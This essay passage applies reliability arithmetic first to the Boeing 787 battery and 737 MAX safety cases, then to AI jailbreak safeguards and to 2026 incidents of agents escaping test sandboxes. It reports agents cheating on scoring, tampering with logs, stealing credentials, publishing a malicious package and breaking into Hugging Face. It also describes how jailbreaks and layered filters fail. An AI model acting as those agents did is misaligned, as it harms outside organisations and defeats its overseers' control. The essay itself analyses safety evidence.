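Nobody found out what caused the short circuits. The NTSB saw manufacturing practices at GS Yuasa that could leave wrinkles or metal debris in the cells. French investigators, in comments attached to the NTSB's report, objected that nobody had found debris in the Boston battery or proved that wrinkles were harmful. They called the short circuit a "way point", not a root cause. A critic quoted by the Los Angeles Times also wanted a proper root cause analysis.

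The Japan Transport Safety Board suspected that cold weather contributed, because all three failures up to January 2014 happened in January. It thought that charging cold cells might have deposited lithium metal inside them, but probably not enough to cause a short circuit without some other factor. If cold did contribute, the industrial cells' record would be a good guide to the 787's failure rate only if those cells had also been charged in the cold. The board called the calculation of the failure rate "probably inappropriate" and asked the FAA to review it.

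According to Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner*, Boeing accepted the NTSB's finding on the probable cause and said it was confident in the improved battery. In March 2014 a joint team from Boeing and the FAA had concluded that the 787 "met its intended safety level". For the original battery, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with a hazardous failure rate hundreds of times the limit.

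### A steel box

The FAA grounded American 787s on 16 January 2013, and other countries did the same. Nobody knew what had caused the short circuits, so Boeing could not show that it had removed the cause. It made a short circuit less likely by improving the manufacturing checks and reducing the electrical stress on the cells, and it added insulation between them so that a failure would be less likely to spread. It also sealed each battery in a stainless steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft. If every cell failed, the hot gas would break a thin metal disc and escape through the duct.

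The FAA approved the changes in April 2013, and the aircraft returned to service. The special conditions had not required an enclosure.

The first test in service came on 14 January 2014, when a cell vented in the main battery of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita airport. The other seven cells kept working, and the enclosure and duct stopped the gas and liquid from reaching the cabin.

By then, the redesigned batteries had flown for about 200,000 hours. At a failure rate of 1 in 10 million hours, the chance of any failure in that time would have been only 2%. The result was harmless because the new safety case no longer depended on failures being that rare.

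The enclosure still needs to be reliable. Suppose a battery fails once in 200,000 hours, and every failure that escapes the enclosure is catastrophic. To meet the limit of 1 in a billion, the enclosure can fail on no more than 1 demand in 5,000. The one success at Narita is almost no evidence of a failure rate that low, and it was a mild test because only one cell failed.

However, engineers can test an enclosure much more directly than they can test how rare a short circuit is. They can make a whole battery fail inside it, as Boeing did, without knowing what might cause the failure in service. The battery contains a limited amount of energy and flammable liquid, so they can design for the worst case. They still have to show that the enclosures on real aircraft match the one they tested, with intact seals and clear ducts.

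### Pilots as the safeguard on the 737 MAX

For the 737 MAX, Boeing made a doubtful assumption about how pilots would respond to a failure. An automatic system could push the nose down if a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as only a major failure because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The NTSB examined that assumption in safety recommendations issued in September 2019, after crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

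Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it had simulated only the nose-down movement, not the sensor failure that caused it. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off several warnings, which competed for the pilots' attention. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing account for how all these warnings affect pilots' responses, and look for similar assumptions in other aircraft. The NTSB had raised concerns in 2006 about safety assessments that left out failures in the interaction between people and systems.

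The scale shows how much Boeing was relying on the pilots. It allows a major failure once in 100,000 hours, but a catastrophic one only once in a billion. If a failure at the major limit becomes catastrophic whenever the pilots respond wrongly, they can respond wrongly no more than 1 time in 10,000 without exceeding the catastrophic limit. Chemical companies usually assume that an operator who hears an alarm will fail 1 time in 10. In the three known cases on the 737 MAX, two crews lost control and the third, on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, landed safely.

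The FAA's current rule on system safety assessment took effect in September 2024, 22 years after an advisory committee proposed the draft guidance that Boeing used for the 787. The rule requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable and hazardous ones to be extremely remote, and FAA guidance translates these terms into the same numerical limits as before. If a hidden fault and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe, the rule also generally requires the probability of the hidden fault to be no more than 1 in 1,000.

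Under the rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. This protection depends on classifying the failure correctly. In its assessment of the 787, Boeing had also looked for single failures with catastrophic effects, and it found none in the battery because it assumed a short circuit would stay in one cell.

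## AI safeguards against misuse: estimating failure from tests and expert judgement

The short circuits in Boeing's batteries were accidents. AI companies have to estimate how often their safeguards will fail against people trying to defeat them.

This section covers large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The most capable models can help a user break into computers or make chemical and biological weapons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case against such misuse. A company can argue that its model lacks the ability to help, or that safeguards keep that ability away from people who would misuse it. The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly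 help even attackers with plenty of resources.

### Why there are few failures to count

Companies usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block anything that looks harmful. Staff watch for accounts that keep setting off the classifiers, and can suspend them or report the user to the police. When somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, engineers adjust the model or the classifiers to stop it. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for almost any harmful request.

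Every harmful request is a demand on these safeguards. A company with millions of users should therefore have far more experience to learn from than a nuclear plant, but it can count only the harmful requests it recognises. A request that gets past every filter looks like ordinary use, and the person who made it has good reason not to report it. If an attack follows, investigators may never learn whether AI helped.

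Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, say that data on harm directly linked to AI are scarce, and that incidents with old models may reveal little about new ones. The lack of biological attacks in recent years is a partial exception, they say, because it puts an upper limit on that risk. Trends in computer crime are hard to interpret because the models and the attacks are changing at the same time.

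Companies therefore create demands on purpose. They pay skilled testers, known as a red team, to try to defeat the safeguards.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how an imaginary company could use such tests to estimate harm. The example covers novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

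Experts first write a set of harmful requests like those a novice would need to make. Each tester then tries to get the model to answer as many as possible. The company scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester relating hours spent to requests answered.

The company does not ban the testers' accounts, because bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it adds hours to a tester's total whenever it would have banned the account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The company then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods than anyone tested.

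To get from hours to harm, Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards only slow people down:

time needed with safeguards = time needed without them + time spent evading them

Suppose 100 novices try each year, and a model without safeguards gives anyone who works for 60 days a 10% chance of success. If half of them keep going that long, five will succeed each year. Suppose also that tests suggest evading the safeguards would take another 120 days. A novice then needs 180 days for the same 10% chance, and if only 5 of the 100 would persist, one will succeed every two years. The company multiplies the number of successes by the harm each would cause, subtracts the harm it would expect if the model did not exist, and compares the result with a limit it set beforehand.

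The testers' hours are measured, but the share of novices who would persist for 180 days is a guess. If it is 15 in 100 instead of 5, the estimated risk triples. The number of attempts and the harm from each success are also expert judgements. The safety case lists only "expert assessment" as evidence for several essential claims, including that the test requests are representative and that the harm model is cautious. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than having no model. Using it is reasonable if the company also shows how much the risk estimate changes when the guesses change.

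The argument also requires testers who are at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying them for each success and not hiring anyone who owns shares in the company. Testers who are better than novices are fairly easy to find. If the model could also help well-funded groups, the company would need testers who can match those groups, which may have years to work on an attack.

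### What the trials found

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a trial of Anthropic's filters. Anthropic offered rewards through HackerOne, a platform that pays outsiders to find security flaws, and gave the testers ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Using usage logs and a survey, Anthropic estimated that the testers spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence range 3,242 to 7,417). The paper reports that the filters withstood universal jailbreaks.

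Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use. ITPro quotes the company as saying that neither over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing nor outside organisations had found a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, contains the newest of these results. One outside tester, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on testing and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and no way to get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

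The rule of three shows how often testers of this kind could find a universal jailbreak without making these results surprising.

| Trial | Testers' hours | Universal jailbreaks found | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters, 2025 | About 4,720 | 0 | 1 per 1,600 hours |
| Fable 5, rewards programme, 2026 | Over 1,000 | 0 | 1 per 330 hours |
| Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs, 2026 | About 74 | 0 | 1 per 25 hours |

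If a million users each spent an hour trying, even the lowest of these rates would produce about 600 successes. Most users are less skilled than paid testers, and many would try the same ideas, so the real number should be much lower. But trials of this size cannot show that no member of the public will succeed.

The count also depends on what the company treats as a failure. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that all 11 involved only requests its policy allows. If a reviewer counted ten of them as failures, the observed rate would be one every seven hours. The NRC and EPRI similarly disagreed about which scram and valve failures were relevant, but both could discuss the same events in public.

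*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) said that somebody had quickly bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks. Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have defeated the safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had obtained dangerous content. Both accounts may be partly right, because a jailbreak can get past a restriction without producing anything dangerous. Anthropic's review is reassuring only to the extent that the company could recognise requests its filters had missed.

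In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. These figures cover only the model's refusals, and OpenAI's filters may stop many of the remaining requests. However, a fixed set of tests contains only attacks that OpenAI had thought of or already seen. OpenAI also retests the model against earlier jailbreaks and attacks it with automated systems. Retesting shows that engineers have repaired old faults, but it is weaker evidence about new ones.

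### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

Users make billions of requests, far more than the thousands testers can try. By the rule of three, a model that gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 harmful requests could still have a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 dangerous answers to a million such requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

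A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce 9,999 refusals and one dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the request's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by repeating the request many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular dangerous sentence.

Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of requests. Each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of that probability by roughly the same proportion. If the worst request in a typical 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or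 about 1 in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

A test of this method used 100 to 1,000 requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50, averaged on a logarithmic scale. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the results instead of only the highest, was wrong by a factor of about 250. The new method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the remaining forecasts must include some very large errors. Its forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

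Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one dangerous answer from a large number of requests. This chance can be high even if each request is unlikely to succeed, because many small probabilities add up. Their forecasts from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers instead of calculating the probability of one sentence. The average error for the worst request was then only a factor of about 1.5, although these probabilities were larger, which left less room for error.

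An error of a factor of 50 is large, but NASA's managers and Boeing made larger ones, and Jones and colleagues were able to measure their own. Their method uses near misses the way NASA could have used its eroded O-rings.

The forecasting method used by Jones and colleagues assumes that the test requests are like those the model will receive in use, and that attackers do not adapt. The longest forecast in their experiments covered a thousand times as many requests as the test. A model that answers billions of requests would need a longer forecast, which they expect to work but lacked the resources to test. The method resembles fitting curves to oil-platform leaks of all sizes, and Miller's objection to those curves applies here too. If the worst requests come from somebody who has invented a new type of attack, the trend among ordinary requests may be a poor guide to them.

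### Risk models built on expert judgement

Murray, Barrett and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI misuse. They have tried their method mainly on computer crime, with this formula:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

Analysts choose a type of attack, break it into steps and estimate each quantity for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on past cases where they can. Experts then judge how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty in a standard test, and repeat this for about five difficulty levels. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts discuss their answers and may revise them.

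A computer then draws values at random from the ranges, multiplies them and repeats this many times. This Monte Carlo simulation produces a range of possible damage, with a probability for each part. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends expert judgement and simulation for AI risks with little data, including the failure of a safeguard. Simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through the arithmetic but adds no information, so the paper overstates its value in describing it as a way to compensate for scarce data. If every expert is too optimistic about a filter, the simulated results will also be too optimistic.

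*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time increased the risk. Nine human experts gave estimates for one model. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the imagined AI became more capable.

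The team also asked a language model to simulate several experts. Its answers gave a lower total risk than the human experts' answers, with less uncertainty. All the simulated experts came from the same model and could share its mistakes, so the narrower range is not evidence of accuracy. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

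Murray, Barrett and colleagues also tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer who notices only 40% of errors would still catch all three about 6% of the time.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the method. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the average damage but not the variation between attacks, so the total probably understates rare and enormous losses. The total also excludes any route to a successful attack that they have not listed. And if tests fail to reveal a model's full abilities, perhaps because the model hides them, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. They expect that this shared source of error would outweigh every other input.

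The calculation also ignores that easier attacks attract more attackers. Suppose an attack is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, 100 attackers try it, each with a 10% chance of success. If it is hard, 10 attackers try it, each with a 1% chance. The expected number of successes is about 5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only about 3.

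Few methods connect capability tests, safety cases and partial numerical studies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, repeats an earlier review's conclusion that this fragmentation is the central obstacle.

### When attackers choose the demands

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that the logic of aviation and nuclear safety cases does not transfer easily to AI. Traditional safety cases rely on a stable design and known ways of failing, but developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may change the model without notice. The engineers at Kahl and Boeing did not know all the ways their equipment could fail either, so this contrast is less sharp than it sounds, and deliberate attack is a bigger difference between AI and those industries.

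An attacker can try one request after another until one works, whereas a relief valve faces only the pressure the plant produces. Suppose safeguards stop all but 1 in 100,000 of the harmful requests that people might write. This would be an excellent failure rate for a valve, but an attacker who automates the search may find a successful request after about 100,000 tries and can then reuse it. From then on, the failure probability for that attacker is close to 1. This is a good reason to measure the effort needed to defeat the safeguards, as Clymer and colleagues do, instead of the share of requests they stop.

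Attackers can also share what they find. If a universal jailbreak takes 5,000 hours to discover and the finder publishes it, the next thousand attackers can use it in very little time. The relays at Kahl also had a flaw in common, but nobody was trying to find it and tell others.

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. A published jailbreak gets the highest score for availability, while one that a trusted researcher has reported in confidence can score zero. The zero seems optimistic, because somebody else may find the same jailbreak independently.

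Combining safeguards may help less than it appears to, because they can fail together, like the fuel tank's alarm and valve. A request unlike anything in the safeguards' training examples may get past the model's refusals and every filter, and attackers look for such requests. Anthropic argued in the dispute over Fable 5 that its filters are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals does not disable them. Engineers make the same argument for using pumps of different designs, but in both cases the safeguards may still share weaknesses.

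The combined failure rate also depends on how the filters are arranged. In Fable 5.1, a quick check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to hacking to a more thorough filter. Harmful requests that the quick check misses never reach the thorough filter, so the second stage cannot act as a backup. If each stage misses 1% of the harmful requests it screens, together they miss about 2%, not 1 in 10,000. The second stage mainly reduces the number of harmless requests that the system blocks. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) also worked on two-stage filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and thank British and American government testers for attacking versions of their system.

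One advantage AI companies have over the other industries is that they can test the real system as often as their budgets allow, without waiting years or destroying anything. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each substance, while the 2002 review of blowout preventers had test results for seven.

### Detection and repair

A company can reply that its safeguards do not have to be perfect if it finds and repairs each failure quickly. The arithmetic is the same as for a valve that breaks silently:

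share of time without protection = new universal jailbreaks per year × time each one stays open

If the safeguards fail four times a year and each failure lasts a month, they are down for a third of the year, compared with about 1% if the company repairs each failure within a day.

The imaginary company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its model and filters every 24 hours to stop known jailbreaks. It pays people who report new ones and buys others on black markets. Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. Since an attack takes a novice months of work, the risk in their example passes the company's limit only after three months. The company has promised to fix such problems within one month, by cutting off access if necessary, so it has time to act.

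Both periods are illustrations, since the one month is arbitrary and the three months depend on the example's inputs. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak would not lead more people to attempt an attack, which is doubtful. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument probably fails if someone can cause serious harm within days or with only a few requests. A repair cannot take back information that an attacker already has.

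The month starts only when the company notices the problem. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak secret and the filters do not recognise its use, the safeguards could be down all year without the company knowing. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks help if other people find the same one, but the company cannot tell how many jailbreaks it has missed.

A company can withdraw a model at once under a government order. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, with what Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as additional limits. Withdrawing a model voluntarily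 would be harder, because the company would lose weeks of business over a risk that might turn out to be small.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice offers one way to comply. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says the code is voluntary and enforcement of the Act's rules for these companies was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

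The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers large-scale risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. Companies that sign it agree to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, normally with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and to keep checking whether their safeguards work. They must also define an acceptable level of risk and leave a safety margin below it. The margin should allow for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model's abilities and people getting around the safeguards. According to the law firm BCLP, companies must send a report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model and reassess the risks at least once a year.

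The code allows qualitative estimates, such as "moderate", and does not specify how large the margin must be. A company can therefore comply without giving a failure probability for its safeguards. This means companies don't have to invent numbers, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a margin is big enough.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" more specifically, to describe how it set Fable 5's cyber filters to block many harmless requests that look somewhat like harmful ones. It made this margin larger than for earlier models. Strict filters make a model less useful for legitimate work. In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable, which still passed requests about virology and toxicology to a weaker model, was not yet usable for professional biology research. The benefit of strict filters is harder to measure than this loss, because the company would need to know how many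 harmful requests looser filters would have missed.

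## AI test environments: the containment failures recorded in 2026

To learn how much a new model could help a hacker, a developer has to test it without the public version's filters. The model gets a target to break into and works as an agent, running commands and using the results to choose its next step, often for many hours. The main safeguard is then the test environment, usually a sandbox. A sandbox is a set of virtual computers with no connection to the internet or the developer's other systems, so that the model attacks only simulated targets.

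A demand on this safeguard occurs whenever a model tries to reach something outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), tests of hacking ability produce so many demands because they favour models that persist and work around obstacles, and because companies run them many thousands of times.

### What the developers assumed

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, it described the setting as "a highly isolated environment". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. This was false, but according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the outside partner that built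 the tests knew it. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

None of these four accounts includes a probability that containment would fail. The companies behaved as if it was close to zero, and we can estimate roughly how close from the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic later searched (a run is one attempt by a model at one task). To be 95% sure of no escape in that many runs, a developer needs a failure probability below about 1 in 2.7 million per run. By the rule of three, a developer would need about eight million runs without a failure to support that figure.

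### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work offline and alone, but agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet and left each other messages on an improvised message board. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

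METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheating method that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

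The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Agents had read online that the scoring software checked how a model reached its answer, but OpenAI's version did not. An engineer listing the demands on this sandbox in advance would have been unlikely to think of hundreds of agents attacking another company to pass a check they wrongly believed was in place.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access before the end of the month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The people in charge of the response closed the weaknesses they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service.

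EPRI argued that a fault no longer counts against a scram system once engineers have corrected it. At OpenAI, the correction failed within a day because other flaws remained and agents were looking for them.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing the 141,006 runs in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving three models and six runs. In the most serious, Claude took credentials from a real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and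 neither had noticed anything.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had selected and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

| Failure | When it happened | When the company recognised it | Delay |
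|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet | 26 May | 19 July, though one team saw signs in May | 54 days |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About three months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About seven months |

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Anthropic's delays were longer partly because it generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the runs had finished. A random check of 5% of transcripts would have only about a 30% chance of including any of the seven runs in which Claude attacked real systems.

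### Two per hundred thousand

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 2 per 100,000. With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior mean is about 2.5 per 100,000, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.7. If nothing changed, the next 141,000 runs would have a 91% chance of at least one more incident.

That interval allows only for chance. The choice of what to count makes a much bigger difference.

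| Count | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Four incidents in 481 million transcripts | 0.0008 |
| Three incidents in 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
| Six runs in 141,006 | 4.3 |
| Six runs in an imaginary 1,000 with an open connection | 600 |

The first row is far too flattering, because most of those transcripts come from work that gave Claude no reason to attack anything. The last row supposes that only 1,000 of the runs really had an open connection to the internet. In those runs containment had failed before Claude did anything, so the 600 per 100,000 measures Claude's behaviour and not the quality of the sandbox. It helps to separate the two:

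incidents per run = chance that the model can reach real systems × chance that it then attacks one

A sandbox with an open connection has a failure probability of 1, even if few models ever use the connection. The fault is hidden, like that of a valve that breaks without visible signs, and nobody had a monthly test that would have revealed it.

Tasks also differ in how strongly they push a model to escape. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A developer who added thousands of easy tasks would measure a lower escape rate for the same sandbox.

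Shared causes reduce the amount of evidence further. The same partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's four incidents occurred, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with that partner for the open connection. The affected runs may have shared a single fault, as the relays at Kahl did. If so, the number of runs matters much less than the number of separately built test environments. If Anthropic used ten environments and one had the fault, the 95% Jeffreys interval for the share of faulty environments would run from 1% to 38%, and another 100,000 runs in the same ten would not narrow it.

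OpenAI's agents were even less independent, because they used a message board to tell each other what they had found. About 58% of the agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Before the first agent found a way out, the chance that any one run would end in an attack may have been tiny. Afterwards, that chance depended mostly on whether the agent read the messages.

The count includes only the incidents that somebody found. High-containment laboratories also miss accidents that workers do not report, but laboratory workers rarely edit the records, whereas noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Anthropic's larger search found all four known incidents again, which is some reassurance. But a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and incidents that an earlier search had already found are probably easier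 to find than the others.

### When the model changes

A new AI model changes the demands on a safeguard more than a new maintenance crew changes how a valve performs. Anthropic began these tests in February 2025 with a much weaker model, and its first known incident came eleven months later. Suppose 100,000 of the 141,006 runs used models too weak to break into a real system. All three incidents would then have come from the other 41,000 runs, at a rate of about 7 per 100,000. That is more than three times the overall rate, and the next model's rate might be higher still.

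A model's capability affects both its chance of getting a connection out of the sandbox and its chance of then attacking a real system. Anthropic's models used a connection left open by mistake, while OpenAI's made their own by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 has an open connection, and a model that finds one attacks a real system 2% of the time. That gives 2 incidents per 100,000 runs. If the developer then makes open connections ten times rarer, but its next model can break out by itself in 1 run in 100 and still attacks 2% of the time, the rate rises to about 20 per 100,000.

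A long record without failures can be almost useless for estimating how likely this kind of barrier is to fail. A barrier with a hidden flaw may hold until a new model can find the flaw, and then fail almost every time. The developer cannot tell from earlier runs how close the old model came to escaping unless it counted the failed attempts.

A model's behaviour can also change during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It found that, as training went on, agents probed their surroundings more often for ways to cheat and sent each other more unauthorised messages.

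Newer models may behave better, however. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the test in which its Mythos 5 model had published the malicious package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If the chance of an open connection stayed the same, this drop would cut the incident rate by more than half. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

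The incidents themselves are weak evidence of the same improvement, because the favourable outcome came from a single run. In July Anthropic pointed out that the newest of its three models had stopped when it identified its target as real, but said it would need more testing to be confident. In September, after rerunning that model from points within the transcript, the company found that it usually went on attacking, so the original stop may have been luck.

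### A warning about the models, or poor security

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem with the supply of tests rather than as four separate model failures.

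In July Anthropic largely agreed with the second view. It said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. In September it changed its mind and said it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

The change came from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that it might be, but hardly changed what it did. Only an unambiguous notice that the target was live stopped it from uploading the package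 by the original route. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that its behaviour was reckless.

Anthropic also measured something close to a failure probability for one safeguard, an instruction to stay within the stated targets. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the instruction came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. These results correspond to failure rates of 10% and 60% per demand.

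The two explanations lead to different forecasts of the failure rate. If poor security was the cause, closing connections and checking them before each test should lower the rate quickly, although every new partner could make new mistakes. If the models' behaviour was the cause, the rate depends on how developers train them and could rise as tests become longer and harder. A year without failures in this generation of models would then be weak evidence about the next generation.

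Poor security and incautious models both explain Anthropic's incidents, since a closed connection or a more careful model would have prevented each one. Poor security explains less of OpenAI's record, because its agents got past a sandbox that the company had tested. It is still partly to blame, because OpenAI missed the signs in May and had not applied its existing monitors to these tests. OpenAI later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. An ordinary precaution can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but an escape rate measured under one set of conditions can also be wrong by a factor of 100 under another.

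### What the new safeguards can show

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has added virtual machines and network barriers around them. Removing connections should leave a model fewer ways out, but it does not give a failure probability. OpenAI had tightened its controls after July, yet in September a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the restrictions.

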